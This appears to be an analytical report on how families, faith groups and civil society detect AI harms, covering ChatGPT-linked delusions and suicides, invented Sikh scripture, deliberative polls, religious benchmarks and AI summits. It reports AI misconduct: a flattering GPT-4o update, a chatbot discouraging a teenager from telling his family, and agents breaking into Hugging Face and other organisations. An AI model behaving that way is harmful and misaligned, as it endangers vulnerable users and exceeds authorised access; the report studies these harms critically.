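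Both men became moderators of a support group run by the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that Etienne Brisson founded after a relative was hospitalised. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* dates its launch to the end of March 2025, while Futurism puts it in the summer. The early evidence consisted of personal accounts. One developer in the network searched the web and found hundreds of pages and posts by people who seemed to be in similar crises, and more than 50 people had filled in Brisson's online form by the time Futurism described the group's beginnings. The group had around 200 members in January 2026, including friends and relatives of the people affected, according to Michigan Public (2026).

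OpenAI had its own signs of trouble by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They found that Sam Altman and other leaders had received a burst of strange emails in March 2025 from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

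In the same month, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study in which they surveyed more than 4,000 users. They also followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study could not show that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may also use a chatbot more. One idea from the study was to prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. But some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed until months later, when the company had heard how badly some users were affected.

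The users' emails and the study date from the same month, as does Brisson's project if the earlier date for it is right. That makes it hard to claim that an outside group noticed the harm first. Users and relatives noticed it at about the same time as the company's researchers, and Brisson's organisation formed in response to it. No established church or charity is known to have warned OpenAI earlier.

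On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. The model had done well in automated tests, and the small number of people who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A week later, the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) called that decision "the wrong call". None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

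Users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. These users did not belong to any group, but they noticed a fault that professional testing had missed. The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, as Altman's posts implied, and it stayed in use. The loudest complaints came from people who found the flattery ridiculous. People who believed the flattery had no reason to complain and would have rated the answers well. A wife, brother or friend is usually better placed to report a user's delusions, because they see the user stop sleeping or start phoning government agencies. A developer that relies on users' ratings will not hear from these relatives and friends.

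OpenAI acknowledged the more serious problem on 4 August 2025, writing in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Landymore notes in Futurism that the company had been giving journalists the same stock reply for more than a month. On 27 October, OpenAI announced that its standard tests for new models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The August and October statements came about four and seven months after the first emails.

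The witnesses could identify this harm but not how common it was. The Times journalists found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalised and three who died. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Many of them were probably ill for reasons unconnected with ChatGPT, and a sample of conversations cannot show which. The relatives' accounts are better evidence on that point because they describe what the person was like before.

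### Self-harm and what families could see

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged and assisted him, according to Tech Justice Law (2025), one of the organisations behind the case. Their evidence included his conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, in which it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI denies causing the death and attributes it to Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

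OpenAI made its admission less than a day after the lawsuit, but counting from the lawsuit understates the lag between warning and admission. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) points out that another family had brought a similar case against a different chatbot company, Character.AI, in the autumn of 2024. Any developer of a chatbot that people confided in could have treated that case as a warning, which would make the lag about ten months.

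OpenAI's own staff had become concerned much earlier, in 2020, about Replika, an app built on the company's technology that let people create chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found some of the answers disturbing. Colleagues disagreed over whether to intervene, and some argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

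Families are close to the people at risk, but the Raines did not learn of the danger to their son Adam in time. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family his intentions. According to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation systems had flagged his messages for self-harm. If that is right, the company had the earliest sign, and the family could only tell the public after his death. A youth worker or a priest would have known little more than his parents unless Adam had chosen to confide in one.

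State governments took longer to respond. On 14 October 2026, nearly 14 months after the Raines sued, eight attorneys general filed coordinated but separate cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, observe that many of the claims resemble ones the states had recently settled with Meta. Two more people sued that week over what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs believe that ChatGPT harmed them or a relative and have found lawyers who agree, but the courts have not yet decided how many of them are right.

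### Invented scripture

In July 2025, the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), the Sikh temple authority, wrote to more than a dozen AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It told them that some applications were presenting distorted versions of Gurbani, the Sikh scriptures, and asked for immediate corrections, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism*. The SGPC cited "numerous objections" from Sikhs but did not publish a count. On 1 October it met AI experts to discuss how to stop such content, NewsDrum reported.

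Better evidence came from Harmeet Shah Singh, a journalist and communications director of the charity United Sikhs (UK). After receiving an advertisement for a Sikh-branded GPT application, he prompted it on scriptural themes, and it produced verses that appear in no Sikh source. He took the examples to the head of the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh religious authority, and to the SGPC's president. The SGPC then set up a technical sub-committee, which met in Amritsar shortly before the Delhi AI summit of February 2026, according to NewsDrum. The Pioneer's *SGPC sets up panel to shield Sikhi from AI* lists the sub-committee's tasks as drafting guidelines, suggesting ways to monitor platforms and proposing responses to violations.

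None of the companies is known to have replied publicly, 16 months after the SGPC's emails. This is a pity, because the complaint about invented verses is unusually easy to check. The central Sikh scripture has a fixed text, so an engineer who had never heard of Gurbani could confirm in an afternoon, with a searchable copy and a Punjabi speaker, that a quoted verse isn't in it. But without the complaint, the engineer might never have thought to look, because an invented verse imitates the rhythm of the real ones well enough to fool anyone who doesn't know them.

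Singh's explanation of the fault is weaker than his evidence for it. He thinks the underlying models invent verses because developers have not trained them on Gurbani. More training text would probably help, but chatbots also misquote books they were trained on, and developers have known for years that their models make things up. The SGPC also complained about altered images of the Sikh gurus. A searchable text won't settle that dispute, because it is about what people should be allowed to depict.

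### Who detected the agent incidents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had attacked its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. The victim again noticed the harm before the developer did, but this victim was a technology company with security staff. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident afterwards.

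Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach dated from April, so the public learned of it about three months later, from the developer. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them may not have known about it until then. No religious body, charity or union is known to have raised the alarm in any of these incidents, and it is hard to see how one could have, since the traces were in server logs.

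### Which harms reach a community first

Each date range below starts with the earliest known outside warning of a harm and ends when the company or government recognised it.

| Harm | Outside warning | Recognition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar | November 2013 | August 2018 | 4 years 9 months |
| Robodebt | January 2017 | November 2019 | 2 years 10 months |
| Delusions linked to ChatGPT | March 2025 | August 2025 | about 4 months |
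| Self-harm linked to chatbots | autumn 2024 | August 2025 | about 10 months |
| Invented Sikh scripture | July 2025 | none known | over 16 months |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 4 days |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models | none known | 30 July 2026 | none |

There are too few cases to say that companies have become quicker. The lags also depend on how willing an organisation was to admit a problem, not just on how early the witnesses were. OpenAI faced lawsuits and newspaper investigations over delusions and suicide, whereas the SGPC had only its emails to put pressure on companies.

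Communities seem to have the advantage when the harm shows up in someone's life rather than in the company's records. Had OpenAI looked, it could have read that Brooks thought he had broken encryption, but it could not have seen him telephoning the authorities or compared him with the man his friends knew. Communities also have an advantage when recognising the fault takes knowledge of a language or tradition, as in Myanmar and Amritsar. In both places the company could have gained much of this knowledge by hiring people who had it. A developer that employed Burmese reviewers or Sikh scholars would still miss some faults, but it would have less excuse for relying on a charity to point them out.

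When the evidence is technical, the developer or the victim's security staff will usually notice a harm first. Community groups are also poorly placed to notice harms spread thinly over many people. If a chatbot made each of a million users slightly lonelier, no parish would notice anything unusual, and finding the pattern would take a study like the one by OpenAI and MIT. Community groups are even less able to give early warning of the gravest frontier risks, because by the time they could report an attack, it would be too late.

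OpenAI has accepted part of the argument for outside witnesses. After the April update, it wrote that its tests "won’t catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot problems. This is a reason to have a good channel for reports from anyone. It justifies a special role for organised groups only if they pass on what individuals would not report themselves.

### Counting the warnings that were wrong

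Myanmar and Robodebt are famous because the warnings proved right. People rarely write histories of warnings that came to nothing, though some were just as sincere. In the 1980s Patricia Pulling, an American whose son had died by suicide, blamed the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for his death and campaigned against it. She sued his school principal and lost, and conservative Christian groups took up her cause. Later research found no causal link. The chatbot cases have better evidence, because there are transcripts of the product's messages to the person who died, but the grief and sincerity of the people giving the warning do not show that they are right about the cause.

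Selective memory can make a group's warnings look more accurate than they were. In an invented example, a group of charities issues 50 warnings about AI products over several years, during which 12 serious harms occur. Ten of the warnings each identify a different harm, so the charities have caught 83% of the harms. But the other 40 warnings were wrong, so a developer who receives one of the 50, and knows nothing else about it, should give it a 20% chance of being right. The charities will tend to quote the first figure and the developer the second. If everyone forgets the 40 wrong warnings, the charities appear to have been right every time.

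Most warnings about a rare harm can be false even when the people giving them are careful. OpenAI makes the same point about its own systems for detecting distress, and compares them to tests for rare diseases. If a problem occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, a million conversations will include 100 real cases. A system that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations will find 99 of them, but it will also flag 9,999 harmless conversations, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. A helpline volunteer who looks out for rare harms will raise false alarms for the same reason.

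Whether a 20% record is worth acting on depends on the action. If the developer spends $20,000 checking each warning, all 50 checks cost $1 million and find ten real harms, at $100,000 each. This is cheap for harms like the ones the Raines describe. If the developer instead delayed a release for every warning, at $10 million a time, it would pay $50 million for each real harm, which would make sense only for very grave ones. The developer could also check every warning and consider a delay only for those the checks don't dismiss. Suppose the checks dismiss 35 of the 40 false warnings and mistakenly dismiss one of the ten true ones. Nine of the remaining 14 warnings, or 64%, would be true, making a delay much easier to justify.

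The calculation should leave out harms that the developer would have found just as soon without the warnings. If it would have found six of the ten, the warnings added only four, and the cost of checking rises to $250,000 for each. A warning about invented scripture probably adds something, because no test covered it, but a charity's warning in 2026 that chatbots flatter people adds very little. A late warning can still be useful if the company knew about the problem and had done nothing, as Robodebt's victims found with their government, but the group is then acting as a watchdog and needs evidence of what officials knew.

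No faith or civil society group is known to publish a record that would let anyone work out these figures. Such a record would have to log each warning, with its date and evidence, before the outcome was known, and keep the warnings that proved wrong. An independent assessor would then have to judge which were correct, and even specialists would not always agree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Until such records exist, a developer has to judge each warning by how serious the alleged harm is and how much work it would take to check. The SGPC's complaint about invented verses would take almost no work to check, so it deserved an answer even from a company that expected most such complaints to be wrong.

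## Whether people without technical training can learn to judge

Charities and religious bodies could check more of their own warnings, and question developers more effectively, if their members could learn enough about AI in a reasonable time. Organisers of public panels have tested something similar by briefing ordinary people on AI, letting them question specialists, and recording their views, and sometimes their knowledge, before and after. Some religious groups have built their own tests of AI models, while others have written courses for congregations.

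### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s, and organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes its purpose as finding out what the whole public would think under good conditions. Ordinary polls include many people who have never considered the question, while open consultations mostly attract people who already feel strongly about it.

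The organisers first recruit a random sample that resembles the population and survey its members. Participants then read a briefing, checked by an advisory committee, that gives arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold competing views. At the end they take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys but does not attend the event. If support for a proposal rises by 10 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, the organisers attribute 6 points of the increase to the event.

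A citizens' assembly also uses random selection, briefings and expert witnesses, but it usually meets for longer, and its members agree on recommendations at the end. Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree, so the poll is better for measuring what individuals have learned.

### What participants learned

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run several deliberative polls on AI with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots. They considered, for example, whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a machine, and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with one. The control group had 1,108 members.

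The organisers also asked five factual questions before and after the event. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the United States and in Germany, where scores rose most.

| Question | US before | US after | Germany before | Germany after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 69.1 | 76.0 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Challenges of using them | 51.2 | 63.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| How they work | 29.5 | 37.3 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
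| What a "hallucination" is | 34.0 | 49.6 | 39.5 | 60.0 |
| What data developers train them on | 19.5 | 24.4 | 27.7 | 41.3 |

Averaged over the five questions, American scores rose from 41% to 50% and German scores from 36% to 48%. Brazilian scores rose by less than four points, and fell slightly on the question about how chatbots work. So participants learned something as well as changing their opinions, though they didn't learn very much. After a weekend of briefings and expert panels, nearly two-thirds of the Americans still could not identify the correct description of how a chatbot works.

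Some of the gain may not reflect learning. Chang and colleagues found that correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell, and took this as a sign that people had acquired new knowledge rather than corrected false beliefs. But people who feel better informed may also be more willing to guess. Suppose 40% answer "don't know" before the event and 20% afterwards, and those who switch guess at random among four options. The score then rises by five points without anyone learning anything. Guessing alone cannot explain the German result on hallucinations. With four options, 82% of participants would have had to switch from "don't know" to a guess, but only about 60% had failed to answer correctly before the event. The table of scores also leaves out the control group, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice.

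The participants were probably more interested in AI than most people. The polling firm YouGov recruited them from its volunteer panels. It interviewed 16,344 members, a third of whom wanted to attend, and 39% of those it invited took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education. But 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or something similar, while Pew Research Center surveys from the time found that only about a fifth of American adults had used ChatGPT. A random group of churchgoers might have found the material harder.

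### Which way opinions moved

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta and Stanford ran ten national polls of this kind in nine countries. In every poll, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose between the surveys before and after the event, by 1 to 12 points, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). A critic could reasonably suspect that the company's briefings had persuaded people to favour its product, but other factors, such as trying chatbots for the first time, could also explain the change. In the 2023 American sample, the share who had used a chatbot rose by 12 points between the two surveys. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues also found that support rose with knowledge in a controlled deliberative poll on AI in public services, listed on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

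Participants also became more critical of particular uses. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed smart glasses with built-in AI. Opposition to glasses that always process the wearer's surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for having no rules on using the glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. On other questions, people who had been unsure formed an opinion. For glasses that select what to record but request permission first, support rose by five points and opposition by nearly four because far fewer people answered "don't know", and the average rating hardly moved.

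After the discussions, 84% of participants thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in private, while 80% thought workplaces and schools should set the rules on their own premises. This is a sensible distinction about who should decide what, and people can make it without knowing how the glasses work.

A larger group of companies supported a second poll that month. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined a forum of 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's summary, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, calls public consultation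 an important step but names no product or policy that the company changed as a result.

### Panels and frontier risk

Smart glasses and shopping agents are not closely related to the gravest risks of frontier AI. Neither is the topic of a deliberative poll that Stanford ran in October 2025 with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The poll dealt with Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* specifies that the law is about predictive systems rather than generative ones.

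An earlier experiment did change a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public consultations on technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to draft a constitution for AI, as Tech Policy Press recounts. The participants proposed rules on a website and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support and compared it with one trained on the company's own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and performed about as well on language and mathematics. This is evidence that a developer can train a model on public preferences, but the experiment did not test whether people can learn to judge AI, because the participants had no briefing from competing experts.

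The Collective Intelligence Project has since run international surveys that come closer to frontier risk. In one result, 28% of respondents agreed that an AI system should override established rules if it calculates that the outcome would be better. In another, 14% said that someone they knew had had a deeply concerning or "reality-distorting" experience with AI. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* claims that the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to help decide what to test. If so, the public influenced which dangers specialists looked for, the kind of decision that the case for specialists leaves open to outsiders. But the organisation gives no example of a test that changed, and a survey answer does not show how well someone would weigh the risk after hearing the evidence.

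None of these exercises, nor the citizen consultation before the Paris summit, involved lay people judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. They also provide little evidence about whether lay people could learn to do so, because the factual questions Meta and Stanford asked were much easier than those a model evaluator faces.

### The AllFaith tests

At a summit on AI ethics in Rome in October 2025, Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, introduced a plan for four religious universities to test how accurately AI models portray faiths. The sponsor was the American Security Foundation, whose founder, Tyler Deaton, hoped the test would give models something like school grades. Deseret News (2025) reported that he thought many models would currently get an "F", although nobody had yet built the test.

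The universities (Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva) published their first results in May 2026, under the name AllFaith. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 150 questions that did not mention religion, about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, credited answers that mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. About 8% of the answers received credit.

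The researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect the answer to each question to mention religion. Depending on the topic, people expected this 45% to 59% of the time, while models mentioned religion 5% to 16% of the time, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026).

The gap is probably real, but the design exaggerates it. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most, so the published gap is bound to be wider than the gap over the full set. They also told the survey's participants to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone may expect a neighbour to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so. In one of the paper's examples of an omission, a model gave the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years without mentioning religion, as many believers would have done.

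The scoring also needs checking. In another printed example, a user who has made many mistakes asks what to do, and the model's answer ends by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual adviser seems to count as a religious leader, yet the paper presents the answer as having no religious content. The researchers acknowledge that future work should test how reliable the AI judge is. They also contradict themselves about grief, listing it in one place among the topics where models mentioned religion more and in another among those where models mentioned it least.

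A second AllFaith study is more convincing. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell a model that he had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another. They tested 20 models on all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and non-religious identities. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). For each identity, the researchers subtracted the average score for leaving from the average score for joining. If a model scored 5 when people wanted to become Catholic and 3.5 when they wanted to stop being Catholic, its asymmetry for Catholicism was 1.5.

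All the models were asymmetric. On average they favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. As a small check, six people from the research group also scored 28 of the replies, and the judge model came within a point of their consensus 88% of the time. The method doesn't require anyone to decide what a good answer would be, because a model that discouraged every conversion equally would score zero for asymmetry.

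Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the pattern bias, because a cautious answer may be accurate when, for example, a religion does not accept converts. The press release, Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), was less carefully worded and announced "clear and consistent biases". A watchdog, like a company publicising its own safety results, has a temptation to overstate what its tests found.

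### The AI Christian Benchmark

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, built a simpler test, the *AI Christian Benchmark*, with its Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics. The test put seven questions to seven AI platforms. Three asked whether Jesus really lived, who he is and whether he rose from the dead. The other four asked whether God exists, why he permits suffering, whether the Bible is reliable and what the Gospel is.

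Seven Christian scholars graded the answers against historic Protestant confessions and the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches accept, according to Gloo's *Can We Trust AI with the Truth About Faith?* Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, received the highest marks and Meta's Llama the lowest. The organisers, who had expected the models to differ little, concluded that two nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave pluralist answers, according to their slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026).

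The slides attribute the differences to the models' alignment, their choice of sources and their weights (the numbers that training produces). These are plausible causes, but grading answers cannot show which of them caused the differences. The scholars could judge an answer's content, but they needed someone with access to the model to explain why the model gave it.

Their standard also determines much of the result. The organisers say that AI should answer questions about each tradition from the consensus of its adherents. But "Does God exist?" is not a question about one tradition, and an atheist, a Hindu and a Baptist may all ask it. A model that set out several views would score lower on orthodoxy, even though many users want that kind of answer. A Catholic panel might also grade "What is the Gospel?" differently from one that relies on Protestant confessions. The benchmark is useful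 to evangelicals choosing a chatbot, although it tested models from mid-2025.

### What tests built by religious groups can measure

The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and Benchmarks* reports that a speaker for the AllFaith consortium compared a benchmark to a college exam, in which researchers grade a model against known answers. The comparison suits tests of knowledge such as IslamicLegalBench, which covers seven schools of Islamic law. *JaleesBench* (2026) notes that the best model on that test got 68% of answers correct and invented material in 21%. The comparison suits AllFaith's religious representation test much less well, because Wingate and colleagues say that their questions have no correct answer.

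Other new tests deal with advice. *FaithfulBench* (2026) measures whether a model's advice upholds a user's professed faith, and *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), from the institute Fide AI, examines pastoral guidance. Developers would be unlikely to write such tests well without help from believers, who know which errors matter and which only sound odd to outsiders. Turning a complaint into a test also lets developers check for the same problem after each update.

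But these tests do not measure dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's orthodox account of the resurrection is no evidence about whether it would help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and a model with poor theology could be safe in both respects. A church that treated a good grade as a general endorsement of a model would mislead its members. Deaton has encouraged people to see the planned grades this way by comparing them to the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval, an American consumer award.

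### Courses for churches and mosques

A course could reach a whole congregation, not just the small team of specialists that a benchmark takes. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, and the advisory group AI and Faith have produced one course for evangelical churches and another for mosques, with money from the Future of Life Institute. The think tank's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* lists Kutter Callaway, a theologian at Fuller Seminary, and Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at Birmingham, among the contributors.

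Each course has five units that combine the basics of AI with religious discussion, and in the last unit the group decides how to apply what it has learned. Christians get a study guide and videos that approach ethical questions through scripture, while Muslims get a handbook and slides. The project's website, Religious Voices and Responsible AI, recommends one to two hours per unit, with a minimum of an hour and a half for Muslim groups, so a whole course takes five to ten hours. The stated aim is to help people take part in policy discussions about AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology planned an online hub to direct them to public consultations.

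Local partners in California and Washington state, including Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena and Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland, tested the materials, and the organisers used their feedback to set the length of the sessions. There is no known published evaluation of what participants learned, and the conditions for learning look less favourable than in a deliberative poll. Anyone willing can facilitate, and a group may finish the course without meeting a specialist, let alone specialists who disagree. The funder also campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, which makes an outside check on the balance of the material more important.

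The organisers could evaluate the course without much difficulty by giving it to ten congregations this spring and ten others in the autumn, and testing all twenty before and after the spring sessions. Some questions should cover what people would need to know for a policy discussion, such as what a developer's safety test can and cannot rule out. If the first ten congregations improved and the others did not, the organisers could attribute the improvement to the course.

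### Which kinds of judgement lay people can learn

Lay people can evidently learn enough in a weekend to say what they want from a technology, whom they trust to make the rules and which safeguards would change their minds. That is most of what a developer or a minister needs from the public when setting priorities. The same exercises provide no evidence that briefed lay people could assess technical risk. Someone who has just learned that chatbots make things up would need to learn much more to tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is hiding it.

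It is harder to say whether they can question specialists well, because the published results measure participants' opinions and factual knowledge, not the quality of their questions. Participants in every Stanford forum put questions to expert panels. Specialists could rate those questions alongside others from legislators and their staff, without knowing who wrote which. Legislators are the right comparison because most of them also lack technical training and depend on briefings. A weekend would not give a lay panel what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, but the panel might still ask questions as good as those of the politicians who now make the decisions.

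The religious benchmarks are evidence of a different kind of competence. Wingate is a computer science professor, and his team included university researchers and a survey firm and had access to 27 models. Religious institutions that can bring such people together with their own scholars can test for some harms to their communities. A congregation with a study guide probably cannot run such tests, but it could supply questions for them.

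Deliberative polls can miss harms to small communities. About half a million Sikhs live in the United States, so a random sample of 319 Americans would on average include fewer than one. The participants might not know that a chatbot invents scripture, and better briefing on AI in general would not help. The forum on AI agents suggests a partial remedy. Civil society organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked its briefing materials, and some answered participants' questions. Faith groups could do the same for panels on AI, telling participants about harms they would otherwise not hear about.

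## How AI summits have consulted civil society and faith groups

Since 2023, the most prominent occasions for governments to hear the public's views on AI have been four international summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host chose its guests and decided how to collect everyone else's views. Attendance rose from about 100 people at Bletchley Park to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). Outside groups did not gain influence as attendance grew, and may have lost some.

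### Bletchley Park, November 2023

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to plan the British government's summit, expected around 100 people, split roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society representatives. He said the venue's size limited numbers and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. The government reserved places for those who had "already done thinking in this area", according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This rule was sensible for a two-day meeting on frontier risk, but it favoured specialists over groups that know the people AI affects.

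The faith leaders behind the 2023 letter complained that civil society had almost no representation at the summit. On the government's official list of confirmed attendees, 46 of the 120 entries come under "Academia and civil society", more than the 40 for industry or the 27 for foreign governments, but fewer than a dozen of the 46 work mainly on rights, equality or the public's part in technology. Nearly half are universities and learned academies. Others are not very independent, such as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that had its own entry. The list includes no religious body, humanist association or trade union.

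The complaint was therefore wrong about civil society if the term includes research institutes, but right about faith groups and mass-membership organisations. The list is also only a count of organisations, so it doesn't show how much anyone spoke or in which sessions.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, attended both days. On the second, she told government leaders and company heads that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). Most of her speech was about concentration of power. She argued that a few firms had gathered the data, computing capacity, talent and capital, and that the race to build larger models would strengthen whoever controlled those resources. She wanted people who represent public interests to drive the discussion,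 not just be heard in it, though she may have meant elected governments as much as charities.

Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* gives a more favourable account. Partnership on AI is a non-profit with 105 partner organisations, and its representative chaired a roundtable on what national policymakers should do. The representative praised the "remarkable civil society contingent" and thought its contributions had shown that including such groups was the smart thing to do. Partnership on AI was likely to find the summit more congenial than AI Now did, because its partners include AI companies. Still, an outside organisation chaired a session, and a critic spoke directly to the most powerful people present.

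The government also gathered views before the summit, and its summary of that work describes 24 events, most with a minister present. The main partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the trade body techUK and Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. None of the six represents charities, workers or congregations, though ministers also met community groups. Officials invited these views after setting the summit's five objectives, so participants could comment on the agenda but not choose it.

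Participants broadly accepted that the frontier risks were real. They also raised risks that do not depend on the most capable models, including deepfakes, fraud, discrimination and job losses. The officials warned that a view in the summary might come from a single person, that participants had not had to give evidence for their claims, and that it left out some views. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who held a view or how many others shared it.

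One passage in the summary does match an outcome of the summit. The officials reported a general wish to understand the risks better, and suggested that a synthesis of the world's evidence would help and that Britain was well placed to lead it. An international "State of the Science" report on frontier AI was announced on the second day of the summit. But the government was planning the summit as well as writing the summary, so it may simply have emphasised views that suited its plans.

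### The demand to regulate present harms

On the first day, seven organisations and five individuals attending the summit issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments to put regulation first, and to cover harms that AI systems were already causing. Their examples included software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions about welfare benefits, and biometric systems in schools and at borders.

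They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones that would require independent tests at every stage of a system's development and use, let injured people obtain redress, and give regulators the power to punish companies. The signatories rejected voluntary measures as a substitute. They said safety rules had helped innovation in medicines, cars and aircraft.

The signatories mainly argued that a society without the institutions to deal with present problems would not be ready for future ones, not that present harms matter more. For example, a government that requires an outside test before hospitals use an AI system for diagnosis will need inspectors, a right of access to the company's data, and courts that can decide who is liable when the system fails. It could later use much of this to oversee frontier models.

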